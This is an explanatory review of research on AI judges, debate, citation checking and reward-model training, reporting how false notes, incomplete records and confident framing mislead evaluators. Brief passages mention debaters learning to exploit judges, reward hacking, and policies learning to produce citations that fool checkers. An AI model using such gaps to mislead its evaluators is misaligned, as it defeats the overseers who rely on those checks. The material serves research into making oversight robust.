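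In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score a summary from 0 to 5. Adding a low score from a supposed earlier review reduced the model's score by 0.43 points. When they required the model to analyse each criterion step by step first, the reduction grew to 0.63. That test used only one summary, and neither study gave the judge tools, so it is still unclear whether requiring a tool-using judge to investigate more would help it resist a false note.

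### Four remedies and their costs

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet. The simplest was one line warning the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second was an evidence checklist, which made the judge list the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each. The third was a page of guidance, distilled from the judge's past runs, on verifying claims, testing every requirement and not inventing new ones. The fourth was a second review, without tools, that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

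| Remedy | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line warning | 18%, 5% | 30%, 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 18%, 16% | 30%, 19% |
| Guidance from past runs | 18%, 8% | 30%, 13% |
| Second review of failing verdicts | 18%, 16% | 30%, 29% |

The warning prevented more harmful flips than any other measure, but it also prevented more than half of the helpful ones. The checklist had the worst trade-off, since it hardly reduced harmful flips and prevented about a third of the helpful ones. That fits the finding about over-trust, because a judge that has already collected the evidence gains little from an instruction to collect it. The second review had almost no downside, but it could only help when the judge had failed a run.

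The 18% baseline is higher than the 11% implied by Sonnet's counts in the main experiment, so the changes from baseline are more informative than the absolute rates. The researchers also wrote the warning and the guidance knowing that the threat was a note from an authority, so both might work less well against a kind of note nobody had anticipated.

Warnings had mixed results in the other experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues. They had GPT-4.1 classify messages from marketing campaigns and showed it a wrong label that supposedly came from an earlier review. The label overturned 10.2% of its correct classifications without a warning and 4.3% with one. But on the summary, the score shifted by 0.46 points even with a warning to disregard earlier scores, slightly more than without the warning.

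### Why ignoring earlier reviews is a poor policy

The experiment with the expert's note makes earlier reviews look less reliable than they usually are, because each note contradicted the judge's first verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right, which was about three-quarters of the time.

Suppose that a judge working alone is right 75% of the time and that a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Suppose also that the flip rates for the one-line warning hold, and that a note agreeing with the judge has no effect.

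| Reviewer's accuracy | Judge's accuracy without the warning | Judge's accuracy with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| 68% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The warning protects the judge from a reviewer who is no better than chance, but it also removes most of the benefit of a good one. Neither version of the judge does well with the good reviewer, since copying the reviewer would score 90%.

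A note can also help a judge that doesn't defer to it. Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one run, an agent claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it, and failed the run on that evidence. Telling the judge to disregard earlier reviews could remove its reason to make that check.

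### When a record has gaps

A source can mislead a judge without containing a false statement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. The test used internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which document replaced which.

For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old document for a date after its replacement. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but they removed sentences that stated the replacement, so the judge usually had to infer it. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

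When given a line from the correct record, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about as many as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed the 24 documents they had replaced as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record, "in force" | Record, "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
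|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, although the two halves shared 12 documents. The judges usually passed the answer without comment. When the researchers let them report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 errors, and the other judges for three or fewer.

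"No replacement recorded" was true, but it was only weak evidence that the document had not been replaced. How much weight it deserves depends on how complete the record is. Suppose the texts make a judge 90% sure that a document has been replaced. If the record misses half of all replacements, finding none recorded should lower that to 82%. The judge should drop below 50% only if the record misses fewer than one replacement in nine. The judges had no information about how many replacements the record missed, so trusting it was understandable, but a developer who relied on these judges would have lost most of the benefit of having a judge read the documents.

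Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three judges, though Claude's improvement was too small to be conclusive after correction for multiple tests. False alarms also returned. The test included 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of them replaced when it had only the texts, none when it also had the incomplete record, and eight when that record carried the warning.

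Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, instead of weighing the two. That may be true, but some extra false alarms were hard to avoid because the record had the same "in force" line for a document whose replacement was missing and for one that had never been replaced. A judge that gives this line less weight will tend to flag more of both.

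### An official label is not a track record

Official-looking sources have a similar effect outside grading. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered dates, exceptions and other details in European Union legal texts. The changes drew models away from correct answers, even though the prompt allowed them to discount misleading material, and the effect was stronger in larger models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents also override correct answers. Changing a document's date had only a modest effect, but stating when its content stopped applying changed the models' answers sharply.

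In all of these cases, a label such as "expert review" or "amendment record" affected how much a model trusted a source, but it didn't show how often the source was wrong or what it left out. To weigh an earlier review correctly, a judge needs the reviewer's past accuracy on similar work, and to weigh a record, it needs the record's completeness and the date of its last update.

A developer who doesn't have this information can have the source's claims checked before the judge relies on them. Liu and Gao used a separate call to the same model to test each note against the code, then showed the auditor which claims the code contradicted. On new code, this raised one model's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model's detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify looked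 even better at first, with a gain of 18 points, but on new code the gain fell to eight points and was no longer significant.

Such a check helps most when a model would otherwise not look. But the Claude judges that Brown and colleagues tested had already looked and found the right answer before most of their harmful flips. Besides the check, these judges would need a reason to trust their own findings over an expert's unsupported verdict.

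## Can the procedure make speakers show their evidence?

A procedure can't make speakers volunteer evidence against their own case, but debate gives a rival a reason to produce it, and claim-by-claim checking denies credit to any claim without a source. Both methods help in some settings, but an evaluator still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Debate with verified quotations

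Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the debaters could see the source text but the judge could not. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and each came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. A program then marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and unverified if it didn't. The instructions told judges to trust only verified quotations.

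One debate was about the part a girl named Teena plays in the first two chapters of a story. Debater A had the right answer, that she goes prospecting with her friend Eddie, finds no radioactivity and has lunch. Debater B had to argue that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike.

In the first round, A quoted lines about the search and the sandwiches, and B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, A replied that Eddie gave this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B quoted more of Eddie's explanation, but nothing showing that it happened on the hike. In the third round, A repeated the order of events, and B fell back on the claim that Teena learns from Eddie throughout the story. The judge was 85% sure that A was right and cited the dinner conversation as a reason. If B had been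 the only speaker, the judge would probably never have seen the line from Teena's mother.

Khan and colleagues compared two procedures: debate, and a single adviser model that argued for one answer and took questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
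| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading the story.

The researchers also made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Judges of debates then became more accurate, while judges with a single adviser became less accurate. This result is the best reason to think debate might still work in training, which constantly pushes a policy to be persuasive.

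The quotations mattered more to the model judge's accuracy than the arguments around them. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and it was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both. Judge models sometimes accepted unverified quotations even though they were instructed not to.

### What a matching quotation proves

A match proves only that the words are in the source, not who said them, what they meant in context, or what else the source contains.

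In another debate from the same study, the debaters disagreed about why a character called Paul was in Tangier. One quoted a line about researching for a meat trust, the other quoted a line about scouting for thrill tourists, and each said that Paul was the speaker. Both lines were in the story, but neither quotation included the words that identified the speaker. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. The correct debater could have shown that Paul was speaking by starting the quotation one line earlier, where the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth.

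Selective quotation is harder to deal with when there is only one speaker. In one case, an adviser had to argue for the wrong answer, that nobody in town knew a man named Haron Gorka because he was using a false name. It quoted several residents who had never heard of him and left out a passage that supported the right answer, about his people travelling between stars for centuries. The judge asked good questions but never saw that passage, and leaned towards the wrong answer.

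In 74% of the single-adviser cases that judges got wrong, they failed to get key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In Milgrom's model, buyers could treat a salesman's silence as bad news because they knew he had the facts. The judges couldn't draw that conclusion, because an honest adviser with no contrary evidence looks the same as a dishonest one hiding it. A debate opponent helps because it has access to the story and a motive to search it for contrary evidence.

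Verification can prove even less when the evidence isn't text. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system in which a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a video is a scam. When a debater cites a video frame, a program verifies the citation if the frame exists, even if it doesn't show what the debater claims. The judge therefore has to compare each interpretation with the video.

### Human debaters and judges with strong beliefs

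An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and stories from the same collection. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser, although debates were about a third shorter. The researchers added the single-adviser condition partway through, so judges' growing experience may have affected the comparison.

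Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single adviser when GPT-4 was the debater. Khan and colleagues later found a difference when they used a newer GPT-4 model and picked the best of 16 drafts, so debate may need skilled debaters. Errors in human debates also suggest this, since in 46% of the wrong verdicts the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

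Judges in these studies had no prior opinion about the stories, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people did. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and GPT-4o argued about factual claims, citing reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser, again wrong half of the time, left it at about 60%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be due to chance.

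The single adviser mainly changed people's minds, in both directions. When it argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if that answer was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right. Among people with mainstream views, correct first judgments turned wrong in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates.

Rahman and colleagues also had models judge debates. Without a persona, the models were about as accurate as people (69.8%). They were more accurate (78.5%) when the prompt gave them a person's demographic profile and beliefs about COVID-19.

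### Debate in 2026

Results from 2026 are more mixed, especially for model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden source or quotation tool, so judges could rely only on the arguments and what they already knew.

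| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be chance. A single adviser didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The human result is weaker than it looks because people in the debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised their score by almost nine points. The two groups' final scores also differ by only nine points, which could be chance in groups of fewer than 100 people.

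*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge that sees the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a model that defends its own solution unopposed, which is a fairer comparison than forcing an adviser to defend a wrong answer. Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and had no effect in the other two.

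In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It treated the critic's objection as testimony, much as tool-using judges did with an expert's note. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

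The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and removing the later rounds changed almost nothing. In the debate about Teena, the decisive quotation came in the second round, but the judge in that debate couldn't see the story, so a reply could reveal something new. When the judge has all the material, one independent critique seems to be enough.

Two advisers may be more useful when they collaborate than when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which advisers try to resolve their disagreements together. Collaboration gave better results in 10 of 12 conditions. Its advantage was most consistent with weak judges, while debate worked better with stronger ones.

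Developers can also use debate to produce the reward in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this led to less reward hacking than ordinary feedback from an AI judge. But Carro and colleagues cite another training study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge, so facing an opponent doesn't remove a debater's incentive to mislead.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

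A long answer can be mostly well supported and still contain an unsupported number. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, splits answers into separate claims for this reason.

*CREDENCE* (2026) illustrates the splitting with a sentence stating that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the physics Nobel Prize in 1921. The sentence contains two claims. Cutting it at "and" leaves the second without a subject, and nobody could check that claim on its own if the subject were just "he", so the system restores Einstein's name. A checker can then look for one passage about the theory and another about the prize. If it treats the sentence as one claim, it may find only the passage about the theory and accept both claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly when its model failed to split complex statements.

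Next, the checker searches the sources for a passage that bears on each claim. For an agent's report, it searches the log instead, as FaithDetector does. If it finds no match, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, because the source may not cover the subject or the search may have missed the passage. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes these cases with four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only the first counts as support, but a user would want to treat an unverifiable claim differently from a non-factual one.

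### Automatic checkers disagree

Whether a passage supports a claim is a matter of judgment, and automatic checkers can reach very different results. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled.

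| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% |

These checkers are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, with a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) between 1.2 and 1.4. They differ mainly in how strict they are. The strictest rejects three-quarters of the claims that people consider supported.

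Goo and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between 3% and 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but they had no human labels for those answers. The error rates in the table can't apply unchanged to the answers, because a checker that rejected 75% of supported claims would have flagged far more than 18% of the citations. The citations in the answers must have been easier to recognise as supported than the test pairs.

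The checkers differ in which citations they flag as well as in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences, 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged were rated as supported by another. If the checkers differed only in strictness, a stricter one would flag everything a more lenient one flags. Two checkers can disagree about most of their flags and still have a high overall agreement rate. For example, if one flags 15 of the 300 citations and another flags 25, with 6 in common, they agree on 272 citations (91%), but each accepts most of the citations the other flags.

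The researchers' remedy is to choose the threshold from human labels instead of trusting a checker's own verdict. They take n citations that people have labelled unsupported, rank their scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α at 0.1, k is 90, so the checker flags everything that scores no higher than the 90th. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations however good the checker is, but a worse checker also flags more supported ones.

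The guarantee holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using passages that were obviously unrelated to the claim, then applied it to harder cases where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of bad citations but caught only 37%. A policy trained against such a checker would probably learn to produce the harder kind.

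Support is also different from truth, because a passage can support a claim and itself be wrong. On questions about whether medical studies had reached a positive conclusion, the researchers' preferred checker agreed with the right answer hardly more often than chance. They consider this the correct result, since the checker's job is to compare a claim with a passage.

### When people defer to the model

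Most of these procedures assume that a human overseer will use the evidence. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a simpler explanation. On factual exam questions, people who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people hadn't discussed the question with it. This fits a strategy in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the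 transcripts can't prove that people used this strategy.

The strategy can outscore both the person and the model, even though the person catches no errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Using the person's answer where they have one and the model's elsewhere gives 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. But once the model knows everything the person knows, this form of oversight no longer improves on the model's score.

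Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with harder questions. In the first, the model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with this guidance was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so neither did better than if they had accepted every answer. Experts who reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39%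 were likely to help a non-expert find the error.

After researching GPT-4's answer, people became more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who was 75% confident and found nothing should then be 78% confident. People did become more confident when the answer was right than when it was wrong, so their research was somewhat informative, but not enough to make them more accurate than the model.

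This experiment also exposes a weakness in the case for debate. The advisers in the studies by Khan, Michael and Rahman argued for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to them was a poor strategy. A model that chooses its own answer is often right, so deferring to it is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight procedure with human judges had beaten a frontier model that chose which answer to defend. Debate may be most useful when the developer has reason to doubt the model's honesty.

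### The cost of demanding proof

Some true claims are hard to document. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges got 12% of debates wrong, and in 26% of those the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. This problem therefore contributed to errors in about 3% of all debates. The figure would probably be higher in ordinary work, because the study used only questions whose answers careful readers had found unambiguous.

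A claim can be true even when no passage proves it, and negative claims are a common example. One adviser correctly argued that a crime agency in a story used surveillance and lobotomy, not brain implants. The model questioning it asked for text that conclusively ruled out implants, but there was none, so the adviser could only list the methods the story did mention. Claims that rest on professional judgment or concern unrecorded events raise the same difficulty.

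How heavily an evaluator should penalize a missing source depends on how often true claims have sources. Suppose 80% of a writer's claims are true, and a checker finds apparent support for 5% of the false ones. If it finds support for 90% of the true ones, an unsupported claim has only a 30% chance of being true. If it finds support for only half of the true ones, the chance is 68%. An evaluator that rejected every unsupported claim would usually be right in the first case but usually wrong in the second.

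A policy trained under such a rule would also learn to leave out true claims it couldn't document, an example of what Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Goo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by marking an unsupported citation for review and leaving the sentence in place. A developer could also require proof only where an honest speaker could easily supply it, as when an agent has run a test and can show the log.

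Better records would make more true claims easy to document. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) proposes recording the experiments and reasoning behind a research idea while the work is under way. In 10 of the paper's 26 blind comparisons, a judge that saw only the final text preferred an untested rewrite of an idea to the version researchers had carried out. Giving the judge a search tool did not prevent this.

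## How can an evaluator be trained to reward evidence and not framing?

One approach trains the evaluator on pairs of answers that differ either only in their evidence or only in their framing. Another penalizes the policy more for a wrong claim made confidently than for one made cautiously. Both have reduced the targeted biases, but most tests focused on style, and few involved training a policy against the improved evaluator.

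Fine-tuning a model to grade answers doesn't by itself protect it from framing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, rewrote pairs of answers to make the worse one sound more assertive and the better one less so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, then reversed 6% of its correct verdicts. Four small models fine-tuned as judges reversed between 26% and 68%, while two general-purpose models of similar size reversed 18% and 23%. Accuracy on the original pairs was also a poor guide to how well a model resisted framing. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but one reversed 6% of its correct verdicts and the other 21%.

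The more robust of these two seems to be the Skywork model that Fein and colleagues found so sensitive to hedges. The rewrites in the newer test may have been milder than the hedge Fein and colleagues used. Gemini 2.5 Pro also discarded rewrites that seemed to change which answer was better, probably including some of the most persuasive ones. A reward model can therefore look robust to tone in one test and fragile in another.

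### A training example

Suppose a 20 kg child needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. How much syrup should the child be given? The first three answers below are correct, and the fourth reaches the right figure through a faulty calculation.

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| A | 12.5 ml. The dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg, and 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5. |
| B | 12.5 ml. I am certain. |
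| C | 12.5 ml. The dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg, and 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5. I am certain. |
| D | 12.5 ml. The dose is 15 × 20 = 280 mg, and 280 ÷ 24 = 12.5. |

A developer would label A better than B, because A gives the evaluator something to check. They would label A and C a tie, because they differ only in tone.

The tie matters because, without it, the reward model can learn to penalize certainty even when a calculation supports it. Suppose the model's score for these answers is the sum of a credit for the calculation, which starts at 0.2, and a credit for "I am certain", which starts at 0.405. It therefore prefers B to A at first. Training on that pair alone raises the first credit and lowers the second by the same amount. By the time A is four points ahead, the credit for the calculation is 2.3 and the credit for "I am certain" is −1.7, so adding "I am certain" to an answer that includes the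 calculation would lower its score.

For a tie, the usual loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when the scores are equal. If the developer trains on the tie and the preference pair with equal weight, the penalty on "I am certain" is less than 0.1 points by the time A is four points ahead of B, so nearly all of A's lead comes from the calculation.

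A reward model trained on only these two pairs could still reward anything that looks like a calculation, so the developer also needs a pair in which D is labelled worse than A. A policy can produce bad arithmetic as easily as it can produce "I am certain", and only an evaluator that checks the numbers will detect the errors.

Tie labels suit A and C because the calculation settles the question and the tone adds nothing. But when an answer offers nothing to check, tone can carry some information. Sadi and colleagues found that models hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones. A developer who labelled every difference in tone a tie would train the evaluator to ignore that information.

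### Crome: changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of pair in Crome, a method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model first lists the qualities that should decide how good an answer is, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, changing as little else as it can. The original and the rewrite become a preference pair.

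For most of their ties, the researchers took two answers and placed them under an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so a reward model should score them equally. Nobody has to specify in advance which irrelevant features to remove, which is an advantage when a developer doesn't know what the reward model has latched on to. The full loss is:

L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

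The first sum covers the preference pairs, where Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, and the second covers the ties. The researchers set λ to 1 and kept only synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about.

The Crome paper compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question. The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

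| Type of reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers directly | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Scores each answer separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, the version that scores answers separately did worse than RRM (65.8% vs. 69.2%).

A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The version of Crome that compares answers directly beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes. But both models' accuracy fell by similar amounts from the first benchmark to reWordBench, 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM in relative terms. Most of Crome's lead on altered answers therefore seems to come from its higher accuracy on unaltered ones.

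Srivastava and colleagues also tried a tie much closer to the pair A and C. They rewrote the worse of two answers to give it the better one's content while keeping its own style. Of all the ties they tried, this kind did best on reWordBench, and the unrelated-question kind did best on RewardBench. The researchers preferred unrelated questions because a rewrite never reproduces the content exactly. That worry is fair, but the matched-content tie seems better for teaching a reward model to ignore tone. Under an unrelated question, a model can score two answers equally just by detecting that both are irrelevant, and it may still favor confident wording everywhere else.

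The paper proves that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. One assumption is that changing a relevant feature leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. Deleting a calculation breaks that assumption because it also makes the answer shorter.

### What happens without ties

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added preference pairs but no ties. They kept the preferred answer unchanged and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to include more of an unwanted feature, such as jargon or flattery. They then measured how often the retrained reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters.

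Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vague answers, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and training made them favour those answers even less. Corrections for length have also overshot. Tie pairs might have prevented some of this overshoot.

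Whether the sycophancy result is a failure depends on what the evaluator is meant to do. Raters chose the flattering answer about half the time, and an evaluator meant to reward evidence has no obvious reason to match them.

A developer can only write such pairs for features they know about. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose what a reward model is rewarding. They tested each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They found six suspicious features in a reward model built on Mistral 7B, including assertive wording and made-up precision about uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence" attached to an answer that gave no basis for the range.

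The researchers then wrote these features into rejected answers and retrained the reward model. Its score on the benchmark from Zhou, Huang and colleagues rose from 69.0 to 74.5. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 70.1, so most of the gain came from the targeted pairs. A newer Skywork model improved only from 75.8 to 76.6, compared with 76.4 for ordinary data.

The second feature poses a problem for anyone who wants models to report their confidence. An invented confidence range is an unsupported assertion, while a calibrated one is useful, but the two look identical in a single answer. A reward model that learned to discount all confidence ranges would discourage the calibrated ones too.

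### Giving less weight to suspicious examples

Preference data already contains many pairs in which people may have chosen an answer partly for its style. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of such pairs instead of writing new ones. They use simple rules to make variants of the preferred answer with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, they check how much the reward model's preference depends on what the rules removed:

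sensitivity = average change in the score gap + μ × share of variants that reverse the preference

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.2 points, and by 0.8 after its tone is made neutral. The sensitivity is 0.4, so the pair counts for 60% of its normal weight. If the answer instead falls 0.1 points behind, the change alone is 1.3, and the pair drops to the minimum weight of 10%.

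The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard section pairs a plain correct answer with a more polished incorrect one.

| Reward model | Hard section, ordinary training | Hard section, DynaCF | Easy section, ordinary training | Easy section, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3% | 50.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8% | 54.4% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the hard section. The smaller model initially scored below chance because style misled it, then rose to chance. The larger model went from chance to slightly better. Both became less biased, but neither became good at finding the right answer when the wrong one looked better.

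The weights also have to be updated during training, because a reward model's shortcuts change as it learns. A fixed list of suspicious examples soon misses important ones and penalises some harmless ones. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard section, worse than with no reweighting.

DynaCF can make a reward model less likely to reward framing, but reweighting won't teach the model to look for the calculation if the preference data contains few pairs like A and B.

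### Pairs that test content

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues came closer to training on content in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026). Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads one answer at a time and decides whether it meets a criterion. They used a separate version of the judge for each of six criteria, two of which, hallucination and correctness, bear directly on whether an answer is true.

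Labelled answers to different questions vary in so many ways that the judge can't learn from them which difference decided the label. So for each answer, the researchers had one model write a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite verdict. A different model compared the two in both orders. If it didn't confirm the intended verdict both times, the first model tried again. The researchers trained the judge on the single answers and the confirmed pairs together, although in use it is given only single answers.

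| Measure (macro-F1) | Untrained | Single answers only | Single answers and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Average of all six criteria | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

Macro-F1 averages performance on the two verdicts, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one. Training with the pairs helped on all six criteria. It also did better than an older method, which scored 86.6, that trains one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averages their weights.

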